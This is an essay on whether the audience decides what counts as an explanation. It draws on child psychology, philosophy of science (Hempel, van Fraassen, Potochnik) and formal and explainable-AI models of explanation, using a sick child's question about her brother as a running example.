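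Children readily believe that they can catch an illness from a sick friend, which helps the girl's father. In *Young children's ability to make predictions about novel illnesses*, DeJesus, Venkatesh and Kinzler (2021) found that 3- to 6-year-olds predicted that illness would spread through close contact, and that the older children were better at this. According to a review by LoBue and colleagues (2023), 4- and 5-year-olds know that germs cause illness and are alive. So the girl probably doesn't need statistics to believe that her friend had something to do with her illness.

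The child may also have a worse theory, that illness is a punishment. *Using Storybooks to Teach Children About Illness Transmission* reviews evidence that preschoolers tend to choose contagion over punishment when given the two as possible causes of a cold. But when researchers ask open questions, children of the same age sometimes say that people get sick for misbehaving. An answer that names no cause leaves a child to supply her own, and she might choose punishment.

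Children also seem to like hearing about causes. Alvarez and Booth (2015), in *Preschoolers prefer to learn causal information*, introduced 20 three-year-olds to two puppets who described strange animals and objects. One always gave causal information, for example that an animal had special parts near its mouth that helped it find food in the dark. The other gave descriptions of similar length and plausibility with little or no causal content. When shown a new picture, the children chose which puppet to hear from, and they chose the causal one on 72% of trials. They showed no such preference when asked which puppet they liked. The study didn't offer statistics, so it can't show whether children would prefer a cause to a rate.

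### One child out of a hundred

Even a child who understands the rate has to apply it to herself. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked their simpler questions either about a group of students with hats or about one student with a hat. The second-graders got 78% right for the group and 65.5% for the single student, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that the single-student question needs an extra step, because the child first has to work out whether more of the group have wands or lack them, and then see that this applies to one student. The fourth-graders did equally well on both questions.

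So at seven, some children probably fail to connect "30 in 100 children" with "you". Her father could help with that step, or wait two years, but the rate would still be the same for her brother. Of the four reasons, only this one would be enough by itself to make the answer fail for everyone, whatever their age.

### Adults want to know how, too

In the 1840s, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis was puzzled by the difference in death rates between two maternity clinics in the same Vienna hospital. About 10% of the women who gave birth in the First Clinic died of puerperal fever, compared with less than 4% in the Second. Women could act on these rates, and begged for a place in the Second Clinic, but the rates didn't explain the deaths. Semmelweis found that doctors in the First Clinic were carrying "cadaveric matter" on their hands from autopsies to deliveries, while the midwives in the Second Clinic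 did no autopsies. After he made the doctors wash their hands, cases fell.

*Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (Vasil and Lombrozo, 2022) uses this story to introduce five experiments with 1,730 adults. Participants saw a table from an invented survey that showed how strongly an unlikely pair of facts went together, such as raising twins and noticing an approaching tsunami early. Some also read a mechanism: parents of twins look at two very similar things every day, get better at spotting small differences, and so notice subtle changes in their surroundings. One group then rated the strength of the causal relationship from 1 to 9. Another rated the quality of the explanation that some people detect tsunamis early because they are raising twins.

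In the second experiment, going from almost no covariation to a perfect match raised the average causal rating from 2.59 to 7.46, but the explanation rating only from 2.76 to 5.74. Adding the full mechanism raised explanation ratings more than causal ratings, by about 1.0 point compared with about 0.4. An earlier experiment had found a similar difference in the effect of mechanism, but it was too small to rule out chance. Vasil and Lombrozo suspected that the earlier experiment's long practice session with data tables had drawn participants' attention to the statistics, so they dropped most of it from the second experiment.

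Adults share some of the girl's difficulty. They can accept that one thing causes another because the numbers are strong, and still think less of it as an explanation. They still care about numbers, since covariation affected even the ratings of explanations more than mechanism did. However, the covariation ranged from almost nothing to a perfect match, and few real rates are that extreme.

The details of the mechanism also mattered. In the third experiment, a vague statement that some pathway connected the two facts raised explanation ratings by half a point, while spelling out the steps raised them by about two points. "You caught a germ somehow" is closer to the vague statement.

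In their first two experiments, it made no difference whether the question was about coastal residents in general or about one resident, AJ. This result may not count against the idea that single cases are special, because nobody asked why AJ noticed the tsunami and another parent of twins did not. The girl asked that kind of question, which neither the table nor the mechanism could have answered.

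### How much mechanism a seven-year-old can use

Parents may hold back the details because they think a child won't follow them. Chuey, McCarthy and colleagues (2021), in *No guts, no glory*, asked 41 adults at what age most children would understand videos on 22 topics. A video on how a car engine works got the highest average age, just over 12, above those about the industrial revolution and *Game of Thrones*. The researchers then tested 240 children aged 6 to 9 using a seven-minute engine video made for college-level adults. Some took the tests before seeing it, some straight afterwards and some a week later.

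Children who had seen the video remembered more about the names and movements of the engine's parts, even after a week. The children also had to pick the real engine expert from two people. For example, one person might say that when one part goes faster, all the others have to go faster too, and the other that when some parts speed up, others have to slow down. The video never stated such principles directly, but children who had seen it chose better, and the improvement was greater in older children.

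The result is more modest for a seven-year-old. The 6- and 7-year-olds learned that the parts of an engine move in step, but a week later they no longer did reliably better on this than children who hadn't seen the video. They showed no clear gain on the other two principles, while the 8- and 9-year-olds gained on one of them. Picking an expert is also easier than understanding an engine, so the adults may not have been as wrong as they seem. Chuey and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to biology. They also describe a study in which 4- and 5-year-olds tried to turn on a fan with a simple circuit. Those who got mechanistic answers to their questions succeeded more often and also did better with a second circuit. It probably helps if a mechanism is short and the child can ask about it.

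The girl can learn that germs travelled from her friend to her and grew inside her, but she probably wouldn't understand an explanation of antibodies. *What happens when you get corona?*, a study of the questions that 3- to 7-year-olds asked during the pandemic, cites earlier research in which children could not accurately explain the biology of contagion until they were 9 or 10.

Her father also can't count on her to complain about a bad answer. Mills, Danovitch and colleagues (2017), in *Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning*, asked children to rate answers to questions such as why pangolins climb trees. A circular answer was that there are trees around for them to climb, and a better one was that they eat insects that live in trees. The 6-year-olds usually picked the better answer when they heard both, but they did not reliably rate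 circular answers lower when they heard one answer at a time. Only the 10-year-olds rated circular answers as poor. "You're ill because you caught a bug" is nearly circular, so a seven-year-old may well accept it.

### An answer the girl could use

Suppose that the brother had the same illness last year and that his sister has never had it. Their father could say something like this:

"Your friend had germs, which are alive but too small to see. When she coughed, some of them probably got on your hands and then into your nose or mouth. They made lots more germs inside you, and that gave you a fever. Your brother may have got some too, but he had this illness last year, and since then his body has been able to stop these germs. You've never had it, so yours couldn't stop them quickly enough. It's not your fault that you got sick."

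The part about her brother answers her question. From it she also learns what stopped the germs in his case, which a child who expects causes to work every time would look for. The germs and the cough give her the definite cause of her own fever in a few steps she can follow, and the last sentence addresses the idea that she is being punished.

She may then ask why the boy at her table is fine, although he has never had the illness either. To answer that, her father needs some statistics. He can draw six children who sat beside someone ill and had never had the illness, and colour in three of them. She only has to count to six, and the drawing introduces chance by showing her that children like her sometimes fall ill and sometimes don't. He should add that the boy probably stayed well for a reason, perhaps that fewer germs reached him, but that nobody knows what it was. That is honest, and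 she doesn't have to believe that germs work at random.

If her brother has never had the illness, the middle of the answer is false and her father must leave it out. He can still tell her how the germs probably reached her, and that they may never have reached her brother, as long as he says the last part is a guess.

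## Does the audience decide what counts as an explanation?

The girl could use her father's talk of germs and of last year's illness, but she could do almost nothing with "30 in 100". It is tempting to conclude that the rate never was an explanation for her, although it may have been one for the school nurse. The reasoning behind that conclusion fits into three lines:

1. To explain something is to make someone understand it.
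2. The same account makes some people understand and not others.
3. So the same account is an explanation for some people and not for others.

If this argument works, it supports a pragmatic theory of explanation, in which whether something is an explanation depends irreducibly on the people involved or on the context. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of such theories tend to argue as if the theory followed from the uncontroversial fact that people differ. Hempel accepted that fact and still rejected the theory, so each line of the argument is worth checking separately.

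### Checking the premises

An account can help some people and not others, but many of the usual examples don't show that the audience decides what counts as an explanation, because the people in them are asking different questions. The nurse wants to know how many children will be away, and the girl wants to know why she is ill. "30 in 100" answers only the nurse's question, and that would still be true if the same person asked both.

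To support the conclusion, we need cases where two people ask the same question, with the same contrast in mind, and an account helps only one of them. There are many. The girl and her doctor could both ask why she fell ill and her brother did not, and only the doctor would follow an answer about antibodies. So the premise is true, but when people ask the same question, most of the remaining differences are in what they know and can follow.

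A harder claim to accept is that explaining something means making someone understand it. In *Scientific Explanation*, Potochnik borrows the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between several uses of the verb "explain". Suppose some salt has settled at the bottom of a beaker of water. We can say that the water's saturation explains why no more salt dissolves, that a solubility graph explains it, or that a chemist explained it to her audience. Only the last statement mentions anyone who might come to understand.

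Even when one person explains something to another, it is doubtful that explaining it means making someone understand it. A teacher can truthfully say that she explained long division twice and a pupil still doesn't get it. A textbook contains an explanation of eclipses even when nobody is reading it. A defender of the premise could reply that to explain is to offer something that *would* make a suitable person understand. That is more plausible, but then one listener's confusion doesn't show that no explanation was given, and we have to ask who counts as suitable.

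If the conclusion means only that the account explains the matter *to* some people and not to others, Hempel had already granted it. The strong reading is that without an audience there is no fact about whether the account explains anything. To reach it, we would have to add that being an explanation is nothing more than making somebody understand. Being funny does work like that, since a joke that could never amuse anyone isn't funny. But a proof that has convinced nobody may still be a proof, and Hempel thought explanations were like proofs in this respect.

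### Hempel's comparison with proof

Hempel mentioned Piaget's studies of what children of different ages accept as a proof. He considered this an important subject for research, but nobody could learn whether a theorem follows from its axioms by surveying what convinces seven-year-olds. A mathematician can tell a beginner that he is wrong to accept a faulty argument only if the concept of proof does not depend on the audience. Otherwise, she could say only that the argument is a proof for him and not for her.

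What a scientific law implies, and how well the evidence supports it, does not depend on who tests or applies it. Hempel thought that explanations built on such laws should not depend on individuals either.

Hempel also needed the second concept to criticise explanations that people like. The physicist Percy Bridgman had held that to explain a situation is to reduce it to elements so familiar that our curiosity rests. Hempel objected that scientists work hard to explain familiar things, such as why some diseases are contagious or why it is dark at night, and often explain them by something much stranger. He attributed the darkness of the night sky, for example, to the expansion of the universe.

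Hempel pointed out that a familiar idea can also satisfy people without explaining anything. Some writers had tried to explain telepathy by saying that separate minds share a common subconscious, like islands joined under the sea. Hempel replied that this picture gives us no reason to expect telepathy and no way to tell when it would happen.

This is a good argument against the view that explaining means satisfying the audience, but it is weaker against the view that explaining means producing real understanding. Someone who has only the picture of the islands can't use it to predict anything, and so doesn't understand telepathy.

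Mathematicians have recently had practical reasons to separate proof from understanding. In November 2026, the Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the AI system of a start-up, Physical Superintelligence, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof had been certified by Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. He added that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

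These are separate achievements. Lean's check involves no reader, and the argument would be a proof even if no human had ever followed it. But mathematicians also want somebody to understand the argument. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

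Mathematicians use the concept of proof that Hempel described, but it is less clear that explanation has a counterpart. A reader can check every line of a proof, and so confirm *that* the theorem holds, without seeing *why* it holds. Someone who wants an explanation may be asking for something that is in the author's video but not in Lean's certificate. Lean also has exact rules to apply, while there are no agreed rules for explanation. Hempel's own rules would allow the man who takes his wife's birth control pills to cite them as the explanation for why he doesn't get pregnant.

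Hempel used the comparison to answer critics who thought that a concept of explanation that mentions no people must be hopeless, because explaining something to people is relative to the audience. It does answer them, but Hempel did not claim that it proved his case, and he still had to supply the concept.

### Can understanding be objective?

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) agreed with Hempel that philosophers should look for a notion of explanation that doesn't vary capriciously from one person to another. But he complained that Hempel had left out understanding, because Hempel described explanation as deduction from laws without saying why such deduction helps us understand the world.

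When Hempel did connect explanation with understanding, he said an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. Friedman replied that we can expect something without understanding it. His examples include Koplik spots, the small white spots in the mouth that appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them in a child can confidently predict the rash, but the spots don't help her understand why the child has measles.

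Friedman thought that Hempel had neglected understanding because the word "pragmatic" is ambiguous. It can mean "psychological", concerning people's thoughts and attitudes, or "subjective", varying from person to person. Understanding is psychological, but it may not be subjective. Friedman compared it with rational belief. Believing is psychological too, but evidence that makes a belief rational for one person makes it rational for anyone. He suggested that there may likewise be a kind of scientific understanding that is constant for a fairly large class of people.

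If Friedman is right, we can keep the link between explanation and understanding without letting each listener decide what counts. Some psychological evidence points the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng in which people preferred to describe a cause at the level that made this difference largest:

P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause).

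In the girl's school, the difference was 0.25 for sitting beside a sick classmate. If people with different interests share a preference like this, what they find explanatory is not just a personal quirk. But they might all be mistaken, so such experiments can't establish that understanding is objective in Friedman's sense.

Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, tries to show that Hempel could have accommodated understanding. Hempel seems to have held three views: that a good scientific explanation is one that provides understanding, that whether someone understands depends on their beliefs and abilities, and that whether a scientific explanation is good does not depend on these. Apparently these views can't all be true, so some philosophers have concluded that Hempel was inconsistent.

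Hu's solution is to distinguish real listeners from ideal scientists, who have what he calls prepared minds. Ideal scientists can tell whether each statement in an explanation is true and whether the fact being explained follows from the statements that explain it. They can apply the theory to other cases, and the question puzzles them before they hear the answer. On this view, an explanation is objectively good if it would enable ideal scientists to understand, even if it confuses many real people. Hu acknowledges that Hempel never made this argument.

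On this account, the suitable listeners are ideal scientists. By that standard, too, "30 in 100" fails to explain why the girl fell ill and her brother didn't, because it would help ideal scientists no more than it helped her.

The solution also has a problem. On Hu's reading of Hempel, we understand an event when we see it as an instance of a general pattern and so can expect it. But we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and we can also calculate the height from the length of the shadow. Most philosophers think that the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. Hempel, as Hu reads him, has to say that both calculations explain, although the one from shadow to height is not causal.

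### Van Fraassen's tower

Van Fraassen also thought that a shadow could explain a height, but only in the right context, and told a story to show it. A visitor having tea on an elderly French chevalier's terrace sees the shadow of a tower moving towards them and asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The chevalier replies that he built it in 1930 and made it 175 feet high, one foot for each year since the birth of Marie Antoinette. Since light travels in straight lines, a tower of that height casts a shadow of that length.

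That night a maid gives the visitor a different account. She says the chevalier built the tower where he had killed a woman he loved. It had to be so high because he had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. Her account seems to explain the tower's height by its shadow, whereas the chevalier explained the shadow by the height.

Van Fraassen's theory treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and it identifies the question by three things:

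- **The topic, P**, is the fact that the questioner asks about, for example that the girl fell ill.
- **The contrast class, X**, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, for example that the girl fell ill and that her brother fell ill.
- **The relevance relation, R**, determines what kind of reason the questioner wants. "Why does blood circulate?" may be a request for a cause, that the heart pumps it, or for a function, that it carries oxygen to the tissues.

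An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the fact to be explained, X is the set containing P and its alternatives, and A is the reason given. P and A must be true, the other members of X must be false, and A must have the relation to P and X that the question requires (R). People judge the answer by how likely A is to be true, how strongly A favours P over the alternatives, and how the answer compares with others.

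The example of the two children shows how favouring works. If we know only that both sat beside the sick friend, each has a 0.3 chance of falling ill, so this information doesn't favour her illness over his. If we also know that he has had the illness before and she hasn't, her chance is 0.5 and his is 0, which strongly favours her illness. These calculations have to leave out what we already know about the outcome, because otherwise her chance of being ill is 1 whatever explanation anyone gives. Van Fraassen admitted he could say little about which other knowledge to leave out, and left that to the context too.

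Van Fraassen held that a being with complete knowledge but no particular interests would have no explanations, because no why-question would ever arise for it. It would have all the information anyone could need for an answer, but on his theory information is an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else.

Critics including Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon thought that the tower story showed much less than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they replied that even in the maid's account, the chevalier's *desire* for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height, and the shadow itself doesn't. He had that desire before the tower was built. The chevalier and the maid also explain different things, since he explains the length of the shadow and she explains the height of the tower. So the story gives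 no example of an answer that explains a fact to one audience but not to another.

In a 1987 paper, Kitcher and Salmon raise the more general objection that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation. For any two truths, we can define a relation that makes one relevant to the other, so if every relation is allowed, any truth can explain any other. In their example, someone defines a relation of "astral influence" and uses the positions of the planets to explain the time of a person's death.

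Van Fraassen can reply that, on his theory, the background knowledge in a context also limits which relations and answers are acceptable. Current science has no place for astral influence, so nobody can use it in a scientific explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this plausible as far as it goes, but rather deflating. A scientific explanation would then just be one that uses claims and relations that science currently approves. This doesn't help when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. A defender of van Fraassen can answer that nobody has found a better theory and that perhaps none is possible.

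The reply also leaves a gap outside science. Suppose the girl was rude to her grandmother on Monday, and everyone in her family believes that illness is a punishment for rudeness. They want to know what she did to deserve her illness, and by their own beliefs her rudeness made it more likely. "Because you were rude" seems to meet all of van Fraassen's conditions. Most of us would prefer to say that the family only thinks it has an explanation, because politeness will not protect the girl from the next infection, whatever her family believes.

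### Putting communication first

Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) begins with the act of explaining. Roughly, a person explains something when they say something in order to make it understandable to someone. On this view, the father was explaining when he told his daughter "30 in 100", although he didn't succeed. If the nurse read the same words aloud from a report to check the spelling, she would not be explaining anything. Explaining therefore depends on people, but the view doesn't support the premise that to explain is to *make* someone understand, because a person can explain something without being understood.

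As Potochnik describes Achinstein's view, judging whether an explanation is a *good* one requires considering who is giving it and who is listening. She agrees, and opposes philosophers who treat communication as an afterthought. Craver thinks questions about communicating explanations lie "downstream" from the question of what explains what. Michael Strevens compares a philosopher who studies them to an astronomer who studies distortions in the atmosphere to see the stars better. Potochnik replies that communication lies upstream, because any event depends on a great many things, and we can't say which belong in the explanation until we know what the people asking are interested in.

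Her main example is about vampire bats. A bat that has fed well will regurgitate blood for others in its group that have not. Biologists may ask why bats share food selectively rather than not at all. According to a 1984 study by Gerald Wilkinson, the answer is reciprocal altruism. A bat that fails to feed is at high risk of starving, and bats that share do better in the long run because others share with them in return.

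Other biologists may ask why bats share food selectively, with the same contrast in mind, but want to know how the behaviour spreads through the population. Bats may inherit genes for sharing, or young bats may learn it from the adults who raise them. Potochnik doesn't know which is true, but either could be a good explanation. Neither would explain the behaviour to biologists interested in natural selection, just as reciprocal altruism wouldn't explain it to those interested in inheritance.

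One response is that both are parts of a single complete explanation. The philosopher David Lewis held that the whole truth about an event's causal history is *the* explanation of it, and that people pass on whichever parts they need. Potochnik thinks a combined account would be worse for both groups. If we add the details of inheritance to an explanation based on selection, readers may wrongly conclude that the advantage of sharing depends on those details. She also objects that Lewis's complete explanation is no guide to the explanations scientists should give.

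The worry about misleading readers seems right, but it doesn't show that an account of inheritance fails to explain why bats share. A true statement can give a false impression in one conversation and still be true. Potochnik acknowledges that she would need to say more about explanation to defend this part of her case fully.

### When the question is complete

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an audience matters in the sense Hempel denied if, once we have fully specified what needs explaining, people's interests still affect whether a given account explains it. Such a case would threaten Hempel's kind of theory, which can easily allow that people want different things explained. The encyclopedia's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* add that an apparent dependence on context sometimes disappears when we state the contrast. For example, once we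 ask why this metal bar is bent while others are straight, it may be an objective matter whether an answer accounts for the difference.

Potochnik's bat example directly challenges this, since the topic and the contrast are the same for both groups of biologists. But their questions are not yet complete. One group wants to know what advantage sharing gave, and the other wants to know how bats pass it on. Van Fraassen's relevance relation can record that difference. Then a biologist from either group can see that reciprocal altruism answers the question about advantage but not the one about inheritance. Potochnik would object that these interests concern what the behaviour depends on and are not features of the behaviour itself. That is true, but people can still state them as part of what they are asking.

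We should add to the question only what the person wants to know about the world, and leave out any limits on what she can understand. If we could also add "in words that a seven-year-old can follow", no fact about an audience would ever count against Hempel.

With that restriction, the girl's complete question is something like "What difference between my brother and me led to me getting ill and not him?" Suppose again that he had the illness last year and she never had. "30 in 100" doesn't answer this question, whoever asks it. "He has had it before, so his body could stop the germs" does. Even if she were too feverish to follow that answer, it would still identify the difference between them, and she could use it unchanged the next day.

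An immunologist might ask the same question and want an answer about the cells that let the brother's body recognise the germ. The father's answer would be too simple for her, and the girl wouldn't understand the one about cells. This is the strongest kind of case for Potochnik, because people who agree on the question must still choose how much detail to give. But both answers describe the same difference between the children, in different detail, and neither becomes false or irrelevant when the other person hears it.

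In this example, the people asking determine what they want to know and how much detail they can use, but not whether the brother's earlier illness made the difference. That is enough to reject, in this case, the strong conclusion that the audience decides what counts as an explanation. But one family's case can't show that every why-question stops depending on its audience once it is fully stated.

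### Explainable or understandable?

Researchers disagree in a similar way about whether we can explain neural networks, which are AI models made of many simple connected units. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that we can explain networks in the same ways as any other phenomenon, and that making a network more complex doesn't make it less explainable.

They discuss an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In a clinic, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. To explain one of its classifications in Hempel's way, we would list all the weights and connections, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category, then deduce the category from these. Nobody could take in such a list, but its length doesn't make the deduction invalid.

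Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity threatens our understanding of an explanation, and that understanding depends partly on the person. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist or a patient does not. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one. Suppose a network has learned to remove the minus sign from negative numbers and leave positive numbers alone. Someone who cares only about positive inputs needs a much simpler explanation, that the output equals the input. We can also interpret a proof. If a computer's deduction is too long for anyone to hold in mind, as in Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, we can look for a shorter deduction from the same premises to the same conclusion.

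Erasmus and colleagues reply to Potochnik and other pragmatists that people need an explanation to understand something, but that "you can explain things you cannot understand". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a baffled listener proves there was no explanation. But it doesn't address the vampire bat case, where both groups of biologists could understand either explanation.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, starts from the audience instead. He calls a model explainable *to a stakeholder* if it comes with a method that enables that person to understand why the model made its decision. Stakeholders include the model's developers, the organisations that use it and the people affected by its decisions. On his account, someone understands a decision if they accept an explanation of it and can use the causal information in that explanation, though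 he leaves open that people may also come to understand in other ways.

Fleisher takes his view of explanation largely from Potochnik, but he thinks it is compatible with the idea that some explanations consist of facts in the world. He also doesn't let the audience decide everything. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was too low, that must be the real reason. Otherwise the bank hasn't given her the explanation it owes her, even if she finds the answer clear.

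Much of this disagreement is about the word "explainable". Erasmus and colleagues use it in a sense that makes every neural network explainable, so a hospital that demanded an explainable model would not rule out any of them. Fleisher's sense is more useful to the hospital, because a seller would have to say who can understand the model's decisions and show that they do. But Erasmus and colleagues could accept that demand under another name, since they also want people to have explanations they can understand.

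Their distinction also separates two failures that look alike to the person receiving the explanation. With unlimited time and patience, a radiologist could work out from the full list of weights how the network would have classified a slightly different mammogram, and so what made it choose one category over another, but in practice needs someone to make the list usable. The girl's father left out a fact she needs, so however long she spent on "30 in 100", she could not work out from it why one child fell ill and the other did not.

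## Models of explanation that include the listener's knowledge

Some philosophers and computer scientists define explanation partly by what the listener knows. With such a definition, we can work out whether a proposed answer explains anything to a particular person, given her beliefs. In van Fraassen's account, which background knowledge matters depends on the context. The definitions below represent the listener's knowledge more specifically, for example as the probabilities she assigns or a list of the situations she considers possible.

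### Making the outcome less surprising

Gärdenfors (1980) argued in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* that whether one statement explains another depends on what the listener believes as well as on the two statements. In his view, people ask for explanations of things they know but did not expect, and an explanation makes those things less surprising.

This raises a technical problem. The girl already knows that her brother stayed well, so she gives it a probability of 1, and no answer can raise that. Gärdenfors therefore used the probabilities she would have if we removed this one belief and changed as little else as possible. Writing these as Pr⁻ and her actual probabilities as Pr, X explains E to her if

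- Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E), and
- Pr(X) < 1.

In words, X would have made E more probable to her, and she doesn't already know X.

Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, retell his example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. A listener who knows nothing about the man or about asbestos needs to hear both that he worked for years in asbestos manufacturing and that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer. A close friend who knows about his job needs only the statistic, while someone who knows about asbestos needs only to be told about his job.

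The brother's case works the same way. Suppose a doctor knows that having this illness once protects people from catching it again, but doesn't know that the boy has had it. If she didn't know that he had stayed well, she would put his chance of staying well at 0.7, the rate among exposed children at the school. "He had it last year" raises that to 1, so it explains his health to her. The girl doesn't know that having the illness protects anyone, so the same sentence doesn't change the probability she would give.

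The first condition is like Salmon's test of relevance, but it uses a listener's beliefs instead of frequencies, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose Bob hears that David has a disease and asks the doctor why David has it. The doctor replies that David has one of its symptoms. The symptom makes the disease more probable, so the reply meets the condition. Gärdenfors accepted it as an explanation, though not a causal one. Chajewska and Halpern think Bob would reject it, because the symptom explains only why the doctor *believes* that David has the disease.

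They also show that nonsense can pass the test. "My brother stayed well and a coin landed heads" counts as an explanation of why he stayed well, as long as the girl doesn't know how the coin landed. It even gets the highest possible score, because it makes his staying well certain.

Another difficulty is that there may be several ways to remove a belief while changing little else. *An epistemic analysis of explanations and causal beliefs* considers a rule that would help, which is to leave all beliefs about earlier events unchanged.

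### The situations a listener considers possible

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) kept the idea that an explanation is relative to what someone knows, but required it to cite a cause. They describe the world with a causal model M, a set of equations for how some things depend on others, and a context u, which gives the values that the equations don't determine. Together, M and u make up a situation, which determines what happens and what would have happened if something had been different. Roughly, a fact is a cause of an outcome if changing the fact would have changed the outcome, perhaps with some other things also set differently.

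A listener's knowledge is then the set K of situations that she considers possible. An explanation has two parts, written (ψ, X = x), where ψ is information about what causes what and X = x is a statement of particular facts. It explains an outcome φ relative to K under four conditions:

1. φ is true in every situation in K, so the listener takes it as established.
2. In every situation in K where ψ and X = x both hold, X = x is a cause of φ.
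3. Neither part contains anything superfluous.
4. X = x is false in at least one situation in K and true in at least one other, so she doesn't already know it but hasn't ruled it out.

To apply this to the brother, suppose there are only three situations to consider.

| Situation | Does having the illness protect you later? | Did he have it last year? | Did germs reach him this time? | Why he stayed well |
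|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | The earlier illness protected him |
| B | Yes | No | No | No germs reached him |
| C | No | Yes | No | No germs reached him |

The doctor considers A and B possible. If she hears "He had it last year", only A is left, and in A the earlier illness is the cause. The girl considers all three possible, so the same sentence leaves her with A and C. In C, her brother's earlier illness had nothing to do with his staying healthy, so condition 2 fails. If her father adds "and having it once protects you", she can rule out C, and the longer answer explains her brother's health to her. For the doctor, the extra clause would be unnecessary under condition 3.

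"30 in 100" rules out none of the three situations, so it doesn't explain the brother's health to the girl or to the doctor.

Halpern and Pearl also apply their definition to Scriven's example of paresis. Someone who knows that paresis develops only after syphilis needs no explanation of a patient's paresis, because she can infer that he had syphilis. For someone who doesn't know this, the explanation consists of the patient's syphilis and the causal facts linking syphilis to paresis.

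Many everyday explanations satisfy condition 2 in most situations but not all. Suppose Victoria has a tan. The explanation "She went to the Canary Islands" fails if it was cloudy there and she got her tan from a salon. If the listener thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it was sunny, Halpern and Pearl call the trip a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

Condition 4 seems too strict. Taken literally, it leaves no explanation for a girl who remembers her brother's illness but doesn't know that it protected him, although Halpern and Pearl clearly meant to allow for people like her. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* gives a different counterexample. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. If Alice tells him "Because you were late", she cites a cause he already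 knew. But he can infer that the birthday didn't matter, because she would have mentioned it if it had, so he learns that he only needs to apologise for being late.

### The smallest correction

An AI system that plans its own actions faces a similar problem when its plan looks wrong to someone watching. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticized earlier systems for justifying their plans only in terms of their own model of the task, which may be very different from the user's. They proposed that an explanation should correct the user's model just enough for the plan to make sense.

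Their example is a robot called Fetch, which may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its body. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives across and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger will think tucking in the arm is a wasted step. The explanation is a single correction, that Fetch can move only with its arm tucked in.

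In symbols, let π be the robot's plan, Mᴴ the person's model of the task and M′ that model after corrections. C(π, M′) is the cost of the plan according to M′, and C\*(M′) is the cost of the best plan according to M′. The shortest complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections for which

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′).

In words, the person can no longer think of a better plan. Every correction must also agree with the robot's own model.

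The person still doesn't know that the robot has to lower its body, or that tucking in the arm does this automatically. If she later learns only the first fact, the plan will look wrong again, because she will expect a separate step for lowering the body. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that still works whatever else she learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, it consists of both facts.

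They tested the method on computer-generated problems, without human participants. In block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten ways, the explanation needed only two or three corrections. In delivery problems with five differences, it needed four or five. For one problem, finding the shortest explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

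There may also be more than one shortest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users valued some corrections more than theoretically equivalent ones, so they must care about more than the number of corrections.

### Working out what the listener has wrong

People who ask "why?" usually don't say what they already believe. In *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024) modelled an explainer, Alice, who has to infer her friend Bob's beliefs from what he does and doesn't ask. If Bob asks why something happened, it probably surprised him, whereas something he saw earlier and didn't ask about probably didn't.

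Alice then chooses what to tell him. Let m be Bob's model of the world, r(m, u) his model after she says u, and e₀ the event he asked about, with e₁, e₂ and so on the events that follow. The value of saying u is the average, over the models that Bob might have, of

p(e₀ | r(m, u)) + γ p(e₁ | r(m, u)) + γ² p(e₂ | r(m, u)) + …

The first term is how probable the puzzling event would now seem to Bob. The later terms measure this for events that might puzzle him next, and they count for less because γ is below 1. Alice subtracts a penalty for each statement she makes, and a further penalty for each one Bob already knew, since people may find it patronising to be told what they know. The higher the result, the more likely she is to say u.

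Chandra and colleagues tested this on 100 people recruited online. Participants saw a map on which Alice was leading Bob to a shop for a snack, sometimes by an odd route because, for example, a street was closed or she needed cash first. When Bob asked why they were going that way, participants chose which facts Alice should mention. Across 15 scenarios, the model's predictions matched their choices well (r² = 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match).

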